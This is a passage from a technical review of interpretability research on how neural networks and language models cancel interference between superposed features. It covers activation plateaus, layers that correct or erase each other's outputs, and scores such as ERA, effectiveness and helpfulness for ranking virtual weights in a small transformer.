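The condition also shows that comparing inhibition with the raw overlaps may be a mistake. If W₁ already contains decorrelating readouts, W₁A is the identity matrix and W₂ should be zero, even though the signatures still overlap. Inhibition should match the interference that the network's own readouts let through. This interference matches the raw overlaps when the readouts are matched filters, and training can produce such readouts. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) proves that when a LISTA network converges to the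 solutions of a standard sparse-coding problem, the weights of its deep layers align with the dictionary, leaving only a step size to learn. A 40-layer network behaved this way.

Both theorems concern the limit of many layers and establish nothing definite about the first few, so a short network could cancel interference well with weights that match neither rule. Unlike a language model, a LISTA network also receives the original input again at every layer and has no task other than recovering the features.

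### The same steps in a residual stream

Units in the locally competitive algorithm inhibit one another directly. Neurons in one MLP layer of a transformer have no such connections, so one layer has to write a correction into the residual stream for later layers to read. For example, if the strong feature has direction (1, 0) and value 5, and the weak one has direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 1, the stream contains (5.6, 0.8).

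A neuron can cancel the strong feature by reading along (1, 0) and writing the same amount along (−1, 0). This leaves (0, 0.8) in the stream, from which a later matched filter reads the weak feature as 0.64. The neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights that Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2021 could work this way. But the strong feature is then gone from the stream, so every layer that needs it must read it before this neuron removes it.

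A neuron can avoid this by writing along (0, −0.75) instead. The strong feature's reading stays at 5.6, and the weak feature's again falls to 0.64. For later layers, the neuron has changed the strong feature's direction from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). An auditor who extracts the strong feature's direction only after this layer may find no overlap and conclude that there was nothing to cancel. Comparing the direction before and after the layer would reveal the change.

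Some tools for extracting features also subtract in stages. Matching pursuit finds the dictionary direction that best fits the signal, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. Applied to (5.6, 0.8), it first picks the strong feature with a coefficient of 5.6, which leaves (0, 0.8), and then picks the weak feature with a coefficient of 0.64. *Sparse Spike Coding* (2008) shows how neurons could carry out this algorithm by inhibiting one another according to how much their directions overlap. Matching-pursuit autoencoders use the algorithm as their encoder, so they subtract detected features one at a time, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder computes all its features in one pass.

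An ordinary autoencoder may be too simple for the task. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the requirements for the best sparse code, which include competitive inhibition between features as well as the usual weighted sum and ReLU. An encoder without this inhibition is enough only in special cases, such as when the feature directions are perpendicular. But inhibition inside an autoencoder, like its encoder directions, doesn't show that the language model makes the same correction.

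### Blocking interference with thresholds

A network can also suppress interference without estimating the feature that causes it, by using a negative bias to push small readings below zero, where the ReLU outputs zero. This works only if the interference is smaller than the signal. In the example with values 5 and 1, the interference in the weak reading is 3, so a bias large enough to remove it also removes the weak feature. Subtraction is better suited to a few strong interferers than a threshold, which is suited to the sum of many small ones.

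Thresholds need to be well above the typical disturbance. In the earlier example with 4,096 features, 20 of them active, the typical disturbance was about 0.27. If the disturbances are normally distributed, about 3% of the inactive features still exceed a threshold of 0.5, producing about 130 false detections compared with 20 real features.

Restoring the signal afterwards creates another difficulty. The function ReLU(2α − 1) returns 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for an input of 1, but it doubles any error in an active feature. After five layers the error would be 32 times as large. *rotations in superposition*, an experiment with hand-set weights, solves this for features that are either on or off by using two neurons:

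ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

The result is 0 for inputs below 0.25 and 1 for inputs above 0.75, so it removes errors of up to 0.25 in both states.

The second neuron has the same input as the first and the opposite output, so the two look like a feature and its correction. The ablation test from the previous section would misleadingly classify the second neuron as functional, because deleting it changes the output for a clean (interference-free) input of 1 from 1 to 1.5. A fairer test replaces the pair with a plain ReLU(α), which copies clean values perfectly. If the replacement changes the output only when there is interference, the pair exists to block interference. This test is derived from the formula and still needs to be tried on trained networks.

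### How errors travel between layers

In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) worked out what thresholds have to achieve in a deep network. They pack T small networks, or circuits, into a large one. Each circuit needs *d* neurons per layer, and the large network has D neurons per layer, fewer than the circuits would need separately. At most *z* circuits are active on any input. Each circuit neuron is spread over several neurons of the large network, and a later layer reads it by averaging them. Any two circuits share at most one of the large neurons that carry a given circuit neuron. An earlier post from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a similar construction, but its calculation for several layers was wrong and the errors would have grown too large.

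The corrected analysis has three error terms:

- The embedding overlap error is the signal that leaks from active circuits into others that share their neurons. Its typical size in an inactive circuit is √(*zd*/D).
- The propagation error arises when errors from one layer pass through the weights of the next. From layer 2 onward, its typical size in an active circuit is (*d*/D)√((*l* − 1)*z*T), where *l* is the layer.
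- The ReLU activation error comes from neurons that interference switches on or off. It turns out to be negligible, because the estimates of the other two already allow for it.

The propagation error is the largest, and it develops in two steps. In layer 1, an active circuit leaks a little of its signal into inactive ones. In layer 2, the weights of those inactive circuits act on the leaked values and write the results into neurons that the active circuit uses. Each contribution is small, but all T circuits can contribute because their weights stay in the network even when they are inactive.

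For a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 four-neuron circuits, one of which is active, the formulas give these rough sizes relative to the signal, with constant factors set to one.

| Layer | Error in an inactive circuit | Error in the active circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.164 |

The ReLUs clear errors in inactive circuits at every layer, so these errors don't build up. Without this, they would grow by a factor of about √(T*d*/D) per layer, or 1.5 in this example.

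The active circuit has no error in layer 1, so a test of that layer alone would show nothing to correct. Linsefors and Bushnaq point out that a network with one layer of computation does not need to learn this noise reduction. It can even arrange its inputs so that the first step causes no interference. Experiments on cancellation therefore need at least two layers, or noise added to the inputs to imitate interference from earlier layers. Similarly, if an auditor ablates a bias that blocks leakage in a deep model and measures only the next layer, the active circuits may look unharmed because the damage reaches them one layer later.

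The analysis also suggests that each circuit should use only a small share of the neurons. A neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through, so using fewer neurons per circuit gives noise fewer ways in. This doesn't mean that few neurons should be active overall. About 20% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active at a time, and pairs of active neurons can form a flat response, as in the on-off example.

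Evidence from training is mixed. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a network learned to compute the logical AND of every pair of inputs using a dense solution, where every neuron helped compute every output. But this task needs only one layer of neurons, so the network may have had little noise to suppress. Linsefors's preliminary results fit this explanation. Toy models with one layer of computation used their neurons densely when trained on clean inputs and more sparsely when the inputs were noisy.

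### A network with known cancelling weights

*Rotations in superposition* tested the theory on the network in the table above. Each of the 557 circuits rotates its own two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer if an on-off indicator is 1. The weights were set by hand, so the purpose of each one is known.

The circuits occupy the large network's neurons with positive weights only, so their overlaps are positive, and interference from the part of the weights that all circuits share would add up in one direction. The construction therefore gives a small negative value to connections that a circuit doesn't use, chosen so that interference between different circuits averages zero. These cancelling weights don't match the overlap of any particular pair of circuits, so an auditor who looked only for inhibition between overlapping features would miss them.

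With up to three circuits active, the network's average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first three of five rotations. All 557 circuits beat that guess for two rotations when only one was active, but with three active, at least one failed to beat it on the first rotation.

The formulas predicted the small errors well but underestimated the large ones. Once an error in an indicator exceeds 0.25, it passes through the two-neuron step and can switch on circuits that should be off. Those circuits open more neurons, which let in more noise. The experimenters call this a seizure and think it starts with the indicators of inactive circuits. Here too errors propagate, because no stage has subtracted the false detections.

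A threshold can therefore look useless on easy inputs but be essential on harder ones. If an auditor tests a negative bias with only one circuit active, and the noise never reaches the neuron's threshold, removing the bias may do little harm. With three circuits active, the same bias could prevent a seizure. The auditor should therefore vary the number of active features as well as the strength of a single one.

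### Signs of cancellation and their other causes

The theory suggests four signs of cancellation to look for in a trained network. Each sign can also have another cause, so the last column gives a check that could distinguish cancellation from that cause. The checks come from the examples and theory above, and no published study appears to have applied them together to a language model.

| Sign | What else could produce it | Check |
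|---|---|---|
| Strong features read and subtracted in earlier layers than weak ones | Simple features may be common, strong and computed early for other reasons | Add a false amount to the early estimate and see whether the weak reading moves by the predicted amount |
| Inhibition proportional to overlap | Related features may overlap and also compete as answers | Add the direct and inhibitory paths, and examine pairs with negative overlap |
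| Two paths with opposite effects | A step function, the deletion of information no longer needed, or chance | Replace both paths with a simple copy and compare clean and noisy inputs |
| Negative biases | A logical condition in the task | Test whether the bias still matters when the other features are removed |

The first check tests whether an error in the estimate of a strong feature carries through to the reading of a weak one. If a later layer subtracts 0.6 times the estimate from that reading, raising the estimate by 1 should lower the reading by 0.6. If the network computes strong features first but doesn't subtract them, raising the estimate should not have this effect. The auditor has to change the estimate without changing the strong feature itself in the stream, which requires knowing where the network stores each.

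Competition between related features is probably the easiest alternative to confuse with cancellation. The features for two dog breeds may overlap by 0.6 because the breeds look alike, even though evidence for one should count against the other. The total virtual weight again distinguishes cancellation from competition. An inhibitory path of −0.6 brings the total to zero, which only cancels the overlap, while a path of −0.9 brings it to −0.3, so evidence for one breed also counts against the other.

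Pairs of features with negative overlap also help distinguish cancellation from competition. Cancellation requires excitation between them, like the weights of +1/2 between the three features in the plane, but competition gives no reason to expect it. An auditor could plot the correcting path against the direct virtual weight for many pairs of features. Complete cancellation would give a line through the origin with slope −1. A damped correction would give a shallower slope, and competition would mainly lower the points on the side where the overlap is positive.

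A single bias can also both serve the task and cancel interference, as with the readout (1, −1.5). A neuron that computes the AND of two on-off features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) needs its bias of −1 even if no other feature exists. If interference is also present, the network might learn a bias of −1.2, where only the extra −0.2 blocks noise. Deleting the whole bias would then mostly measure its contribution to the task.

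## Measuring whether a language model corrects interference at all

Before searching a language model for cancelling weights, an auditor should check that the model corrects interference at all. Even a small transformer has so many virtual weights that some paths will offset each other by chance. If later layers passed small errors on unchanged, most apparent cancelling weights would be such coincidences. Researchers can test for correction without reading the model's weights, by disturbing its activations and measuring how much the activations in later layers change.

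### Activation plateaus

The interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) describes an early test on GPT-2 small. The test rotates the activation vector at the last token of a short text towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed, and lets the model continue from there. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When the rotation started from a random vector instead of one the model had produced, the output changed immediately. The region around a real activation where the output barely changes is called an activation plateau.

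Thresholds like those in the previous section could produce such a plateau. If about 100 of 20,000 features are active, a random perturbation adds a little to thousands of inactive ones, and each addition may be too small to pass the threshold. But the report also notes that the result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations.

The report's second finding was that perturbations towards another real activation changed the output sooner than random ones. Heimersheim later became less confident in this finding, because the choice of random directions could explain much of the difference. Random directions with the same covariance as real activations had far more effect than directions drawn uniformly, so using uniform directions as the control can make many other directions look unusually effective.

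*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that artificial activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features lacked the plateaus of real activations. Either the autoencoder misses something the model relies on, or the plateaus depend on which features occur together.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the part of the network responsible. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved GPT-2 Large's activation from its value on the first prompt to its value on the second. For some pairs, the activations in later layers stayed close to their values on the first prompt for much of the way, forming a plateau, and then switched abruptly to their values on the second. For other pairs, they changed steadily. Where there was a plateau, each further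 layer made it flatter and the switch sharper.

They then froze parts of the model by replacing each block's output with its average over the whole path. Freezing the attention blocks made little difference, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without LayerNorm, the step that rescales activations before each block, behaved almost the same as the original.

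Plateaus can reveal only nonlinear correction, so a model without them could still contain cancelling weights. In a linear network, a perturbation ten times as large has ten times the effect, so there is no plateau even if every readout is a perfect decorrelating detector.

### Comparing single directions with mixtures

A plateau shows only that a model resists small changes. A model that corrects for superposition should also let real features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this selectivity "feature-specific error correction", and test for it by comparing perturbations along single candidate features with those along mixtures of two.

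Their main experiments use Gemma-2-9B. They perturb the activation a at layer 2 and measure how far the activation moves at the second-to-last layer. For a direction d of length one, perpendicular to a, a perturbation of angle α gives

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · d

The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which the change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest change that the less responsive direction can produce. The measured change is the median over 30 short web texts.

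For a pair of perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, they also perturb along mixtures

d = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

where φ runs from 0 to 90 degrees. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the single directions, they fit the angles for the mixtures with the curve

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so *p* measures only how mixtures compare with single directions. At *p* = 2 the curve is a circle in the rescaled coordinates, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a single direction. A larger *p* makes the curve bulge towards a square, and it becomes a square when each direction has an independent threshold.

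An equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions breaks the plateau at an angle whose sine is 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times the sine for either direction alone. This factor is 1.05 at *p* = 2.3 and 1.12 at *p* = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as *p* grows. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 40 degrees and *p* is 2.3, an equal mixture breaks it at about 42 degrees, so the experiment has to detect a difference of about 2 degrees.

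### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

The curve comes from a model in which the response to a perturbation v depends on the sum

w₁|f₁·v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂·v|ᵖ + …

where the fᵢ are the feature directions and the wᵢ their sensitivities. When *p* is 2, this sum is a quadratic form, vᵀAv, and the matrix A has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the activation has dimensions. It can't single out many more directions than that.

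The three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane show the problem. With equal sensitivities, a perturbation of length one along feature 1 gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5. A perturbation of the same length perpendicular to feature 1, in a direction that isn't a feature, gives 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. Every other direction also gives 1.5, so the network would respond equally to features and to noise.

Raising the exponent to *p* = 6 breaks the tie, with sums of 1.03 for the feature and 0.84 for the other direction. In this crowded plane, *p* has to exceed 4 to favour the feature. At *p* = 3 the non-feature direction has the larger sum (1.30 against 1.25). For perpendicular features of equal sensitivity, any *p* above 2 makes a single feature more effective than a mixture. An exponent above 2 can therefore favour features, but whether it does also depends on how tightly they are packed.

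The quadratic case includes every linear network, because the squared length of a linear response is a quadratic form. The exponent test therefore cannot detect the decorrelating and MMSE readouts, and neither can the search for plateaus.

### Results in six models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate features. The first were contrastive directions, which are average differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these, covering ten natural languages, nine programming languages, and concepts such as gender and wealth. The second were directions found by MELBO, which searches without labels for the directions with the largest effect on later layers. The third were the 33 most active features of an autoencoder dictionary for layer 2.

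Three other kinds of directions served as controls. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the directions along which activations vary most, and random directions have no structure. Random-difference directions are the strictest control because they average differences between real activations, as the contrastive directions do, but use pairs of unrelated prompts.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean *p* | 95% confidence interval | Median *p* |
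|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result is the most convincing, because the contrastive directions differ from the random-difference ones only in the shared concept. The MELBO interval barely excludes 2. MELBO also selects directions for their large effect, which may by itself favour single directions over mixtures.

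The contrastive result held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. In Gemma, it also held under changes to the layers, token position, threshold, text source, perturbation method and measure of change. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these variations.

A further test rotated 40 contrastive pairs step by step towards random directions. The exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0, so it tracks how close the pairs are to the contrastive directions.

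The later effects of two directions could partly cancel, which would confound the measurement. If those effects have a correlation of −0.1, a mixture must be about 5% larger than either direction alone to have the same effect, even in a linear network, and this looks like an exponent of about 2.4. Reversing the sign of one direction would expose the problem, because the mixture would then break the plateau early, but the published sweeps only combine positive amounts of both. Cancellation could easily distort the result for a single pair, but it could explain an average over 318 pairs only if the correlations were mostly negative for contrastive directions and not for the controls, and there is no obvious reason for that.

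### A denoising network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried their method on a small network from Vaintrob (2026), in *A tale of three theories*. Its input is a long list of features, two of which have the value 1 and the rest 0, with random noise added to every entry. It has to return the clean list after passing it through a hidden layer with fewer neurons than features. With E for the matrix into the hidden layer, the version they used computes

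y = c₂ · Eᵀ tanh³(c₁ · Ex)

Each feature has a random pattern of +1 and −1 over a small share of the neurons and zeros elsewhere. With 8,192 features and 1,024 neurons, a pattern covers about 100 neurons. The function tanh³ is nearly flat around zero, so an input of 0.2 gives only 0.008 while an input of 1 gives 0.44. The output matrix is the transpose of E, so the network reads each feature with a matched filter, and contributions from other features partly average out. Much of the noise reduction comes from this averaging, because the input noise at each neuron is about five times as large as one active feature's contribution.

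The network is more sensitive to perturbations along features than along random directions because tanh³ is flat near zero. A perturbation of size *s* along one feature changes about 100 neurons by *s* each. A random perturbation of the same size spreads over all 1,024 neurons and typically changes each by about 0.3*s*, and tanh³ suppresses most of that smaller change. In this network, perturbations along single features broke the plateau at sizes of 4.1 to 4.3, those along an equal mixture of two features at 4.7, and those along random directions at 5.9.

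For known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 at loads of 4, 8 and 16 features per neuron, and was highest at the highest load. It again fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from the true features. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8, it was between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to the values for language models. The language models' true features could therefore have higher exponents than the imperfect candidates. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't rely much on the exact numbers because the network is small and has an unusual activation function.

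In the toy network, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fixed E at random and fitted only the two scales c₁ and c₂, so no weight exists just to offset another. The same weights carry the signal and help correct interference. An auditor who measures a high exponent therefore can't conclude from it alone that a network has separate cancelling weights.

In the networks Vaintrob trained, the weights settled almost exactly on five values when there was no superposition. With three features per neuron, the weights formed similar clusters, but with a random-looking scatter inside each. Vaintrob attributes the scatter to conflicts between overlapping features. Some of it may be fine-tuned cancellation, since each weight settles where the loss is lowest given the overlaps around it, but Vaintrob did not test this.

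### Other explanations for the plateaus

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could reflect a general robustness unrelated to superposition. They note that plateaus could also arise if real activations lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the larger space and later layers push stray activations back onto it. In either case, they point out, the difference between candidate features and controls remains, but its meaning would change.

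*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) provides evidence for such a return. It compares natural activations from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with synthetic ones that have the same mean and covariance. Natural activations usually grow longer from layer to layer. The synthetic ones shrank at many layers, which means that the layers' outputs partly cancelled them, and then gradually began to grow at the natural rate. The layers also stretched a region between two natural activations, which pushes the two apart, but generally did not do this between two synthetic ones.

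These basins affect behaviour. When Finlayson and colleagues moved Llama 3 8B Instruct's activation at one response token across a basin boundary, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue, and its activations at later tokens stayed on the refusing side. A large enough error therefore persists, as a wrong decision does in a radio receiver that subtracts strong signals first.

A return to the manifold could also produce an exponent above 2, if changing one concept keeps activations closer to natural ones than mixing two changes does. The random-difference control doesn't fully rule this out, because averaging 30 unrelated differences may produce a direction that doesn't occur in natural text, even though the activations are real. An auditor would search differently for interference correction than for a return to the manifold, because weights that pull activations back to a region need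 not match the overlap between any two features.

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise the exponent *p* and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

### Components that erase earlier outputs

Some researchers have instead observed parts of a model removing what other parts wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case in a language model with four layers and 512 dimensions. One attention head in the first layer wrote a vector that stayed in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads together removed about 91% of it.

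To check that the six heads' removal was a response to the first head's output, Janiak and colleagues hid that output from them but left it in the stream. After the third layer's attention, 91% of the vector remained, compared with 12% normally. The clean-up also made the results of a standard method, which measures each component's direct effect on the output, misleading. By this measure, the first head favoured "bottom" after a sentence about a cupboard, but the result was the same when the head received unrelated text.

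Janiak and colleagues interpret this as memory management, which clears the stream for new information. The timing fits that interpretation, since a whole layer could use the vector before its removal. But an old vector only takes up space because it would disturb whatever later layers write in overlapping directions, so a weight that removes it for that reason is a cancelling weight. The experiment doesn't show whether the removal helped any other readout. The head's apparent effect on the tested words also hardly depended on its input. That resembles a constant offset, like the two position paths that cancel in the one-layer transformer, more than stored information about the text.

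Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, looked for erasure in the weights of 12 larger models. They compared the directions each MLP neuron reads with the direction it writes. The early and middle layers were dominated by neurons that add to what they detect, while later layers tended towards "depletion" neurons, which write in roughly the opposite direction. The depletion neurons may include those that Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2021.

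The weights alone aren't enough to tell what such a neuron is for. A neuron that lowers the model's probability that the next word is "review" could be correcting interference, clearing space, or rejecting a bad guess, which is part of the task. These neurons also have a gate, and a slightly negative gate input can reverse a depletion neuron's effect. The classification would also miss the cancelling neuron from the previous section that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (0, −0.75), because those directions are perpendicular.

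Newer work suggests that offsetting is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, typically with a cosine similarity between −0.15 and −0.3, while layers further apart did not. The opposition was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and appeared about a fifth of the way through.

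When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. To test whether the next layer weakened everything equally, they calculated its response to small changes along the strongest directions of that contribution. The responses clustered around −1 (complete removal) and +0.5 (reinforcement), so the next layer is selective.

The need to free space doesn't explain this well, because information that disappears after one layer is available to only one layer. Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several possible features and the next layer, using more context, removes the wrong ones. At the last part of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next would keep only "million". This removal would be functional, since a network with unlimited dimensions might do the same. But cancelling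 interference would also remove features completely if they were active only because their directions overlap with others. Patrawala and colleagues did not test their proposal or identify what the layers remove.

GPT-2 was one of the two families without this opposition between neighbouring layers, yet it has clear activation plateaus. A model can therefore correct small errors without neighbouring layers reversing each other, and an auditor shouldn't treat the two effects as one mechanism.

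### From correction to individual weights

Together, the perturbation experiments make it likely that language models correct small errors and treat some meaningful directions differently from noise. None of them identifies the weights responsible. The freezing experiment comes closest, but it only narrows the search to the MLPs, and each MLP in GPT-2 Large has about 13 million weights. Freezing an MLP also stops all its other computation on the changed token, so the loss of the plateau doesn't show which weights cancel interference and which are functional.

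An auditor could connect the two levels by ablating a candidate weight and repeating the perturbation. If the weight blocks interference from feature 2 in the readout of feature 1, a smaller perturbation along feature 2 should disturb that readout once the weight is ablated. The response to feature 1 itself should stay the same. No published study appears to have tried this on a language model. In a network like Vaintrob's, ablating any weight would probably change the response to feature 1 too, because every weight also carries signal.

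## Scoring individual weights by their effect

An auditor looking for the weights behind a model's behaviour can score every virtual weight and read the high-scoring ones first. Researchers have tried at least six such scores. The one that takes the least compute needs only the weight matrices, while the one that takes the most can require a separate ablation for each weight. All six are meant to separate functional weights from interference, and none has a category for cancelling weights. A weight that cancels interference perfectly can score zero on some of them and high on others.

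### Scores based on size and shared activity

In the table, V is the virtual weight from a source feature to a target feature, aₛ and aₜ are the two features' activations, and E is an average over inputs.

| Score | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw size | Absolute value of V | Weight matrices |
| Frequency | Share of inputs on which both features are active | Recorded activations |
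| Expected residual attribution (ERA) | V × E[aₛ, counted only when aₜ > 0] | Recorded activations |
| Target-weighted ERA (TWERA) | V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ] | Recorded activations |
| Effectiveness | Estimated change in the output distribution without the weight | Activations and output probabilities |
| Helpfulness | Average rise in loss without the weight | Correct outputs, and usually one ablation per weight |

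The size of a virtual weight can mislead because two features may have a large weight between them without ever being active on the same input. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens for this reason. ERA corrects for this by averaging the source feature's contribution while the target feature is active. TWERA gives more influence to inputs on which the target is strongly active. Frequency does not include the virtual weight, so a pair of features that often occur together scores highly even if the weight between them is zero.

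For example, suppose a source feature is active on 2% of inputs, always with strength 1, and has weights to three targets. Target B is active on 4% of inputs with strength 2, including half of the inputs where the source is active.

| Target | V | Frequency | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, never active together with the source | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, active half the time that the source is | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
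| C, which the weight keeps inactive | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three scores correctly rank B above A, but they also score the weight to C as zero. If C would otherwise respond to interference from the source, this weight cancels that interference, and it scores zero because it keeps C inactive. The same happens if the task requires the source to suppress C. Scores based on shared activity are therefore unsuitable for finding weights that suppress their targets.

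### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Effectiveness and helpfulness follow a weight's influence to the model's output. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Let pⱼ be the probability of token *j* and cⱼ the weight's contribution to its logit. Effectiveness is

½ E[Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ)²]

The expression in brackets is the variance of the contributions under the model's output probabilities. If a weight raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because such a shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The whole formula approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight, which is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

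A weight *w* that targets a single logit contributes *sw* to it, where *s* is the source's activation. With *p* for the probability of that token, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s²p(1 − p)]

This expression separates the weight from an average that doesn't depend on it, so one pass over the data is enough to score all such weights.

Helpfulness also takes account of which token was correct. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Removing the weight lowers one logit by *sw*, which multiplies the sum in the denominator of the softmax by 1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)). The average rise in loss is therefore

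helpfulness = E[ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·c]

where *c* is 1 if the targeted token is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose *w* = 1, *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.2.

1. The denominator shrinks to 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.368) = 0.874 of its former size.
2. If another token is correct, the loss changes by ln 0.874 = −0.135. Removing the weight helps.
3. If the targeted token is correct, the loss changes by 1 − 0.135 = 0.865. Removing the weight hurts.
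4. If the targeted token is correct 20% of the time, the average is 0.2 × 0.865 − 0.8 × 0.135 = 0.065.
5. If the source is active on one token in a thousand, the helpfulness per token is 0.000065.

The weight is helpful if its token is correct more than 13.5% of the time. Its effectiveness is 0.08 per occurrence of the source. A weight three times as large, 3, towards a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.00045. If that token is never correct, the larger weight's helpfulness is slightly negative.

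In the worked example, the model gives the token a probability of 20%, and the token is correct 20% of the time. Helpfulness therefore equals the exact KL divergence, which is never negative, so a weight can be harmful only where the model's probabilities are wrong. Training most strongly corrects the errors that add the most to the loss, so we should expect few harmful weights among the most effective ones.

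Weights to internal features need an extra step. Turner and colleagues subtract the weight's contribution from the feature's input, reapply the feature's threshold and measure how much the feature's activation changes. This counts the effect of the weight that keeps C inactive, because C would activate without it.

### How the cheap scores did in toy models

Olah and colleagues tried the scores that take little compute on networks small enough to ablate every weight. Their first network stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. They stopped its training early because the weights at that point looked more like those of features in a real language model. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the functional weights were clearly positive in both copies.

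Features in real models can be harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point to a language-model feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, whose real and interference weights overlap in size. They built the network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to reproduce this overlap. Its ideal weights connect features only within groups of 16, with a tenth of the possible connections present in each group. Each input feature is active 30% of the time. They had to search for settings that gave realistic results, and the resemblance weakened when they trained the network to convergence.

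Olah and colleagues then tested how well raw size, frequency, ERA and TWERA identify the real weights, using their loss threshold of 0.0001 to decide which weights were real. They first measured precision, the share of selected weights that are real, and recall, the share of real weights that are selected. Recall treats all real weights alike, although missing one important weight can be worse than missing many minor ones. When they instead added up the loss effects of the selected weights, they found the results "much more promising".

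Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on their copy of the network and added two kinds of score that take more compute. Expected Gradients averages how sensitive the loss is to a weight at random points between the weight's full value and zero. The other kind learns a ranking by training. Both far outperformed the four low-compute scores and came close to the result obtainable by knowing each weight's individual effect on the loss.

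This test may underestimate how well ERA and TWERA work. The toy network's input features are independent, so shared activity provides little information about which connections matter. In language, features for French words are often active together and rarely active with features for computer code, so shared activity provides more information for these scores to use.

### A transformer with 331 million virtual weights

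Turner, Wu and Batson trained a language model small enough to measure in detail. It has one layer, with four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The training data was about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They left out normalisation, so every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

The expanded model replaces the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplies out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gives 331 million virtual weights. About 105 million of these help determine which positions the attention heads attend to, and the rest lead to features or logits. The expanded model reproduces the original's output once a correction for the transcoder's errors is added back.

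The word ACETYLCHOLINE shows why single connections are hard to read. After "IN", the direct path gives its highest value to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". No path ranks the correct "E" first, but all three give it a fairly high value, so it has the highest total. The misleading direct weight from "IN" to "utions" has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of that token's most effective weights, and negative helpfulness. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and both are plausible.

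The largest weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they went to the Chinese full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters, and all of these helped. Ranking by effectiveness doesn't always separate helpful weights from harmful ones. One feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, mainly French, but its largest weights go to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking by effectiveness moved these weights down, but harmful weights remained mixed with helpful ones near the top.

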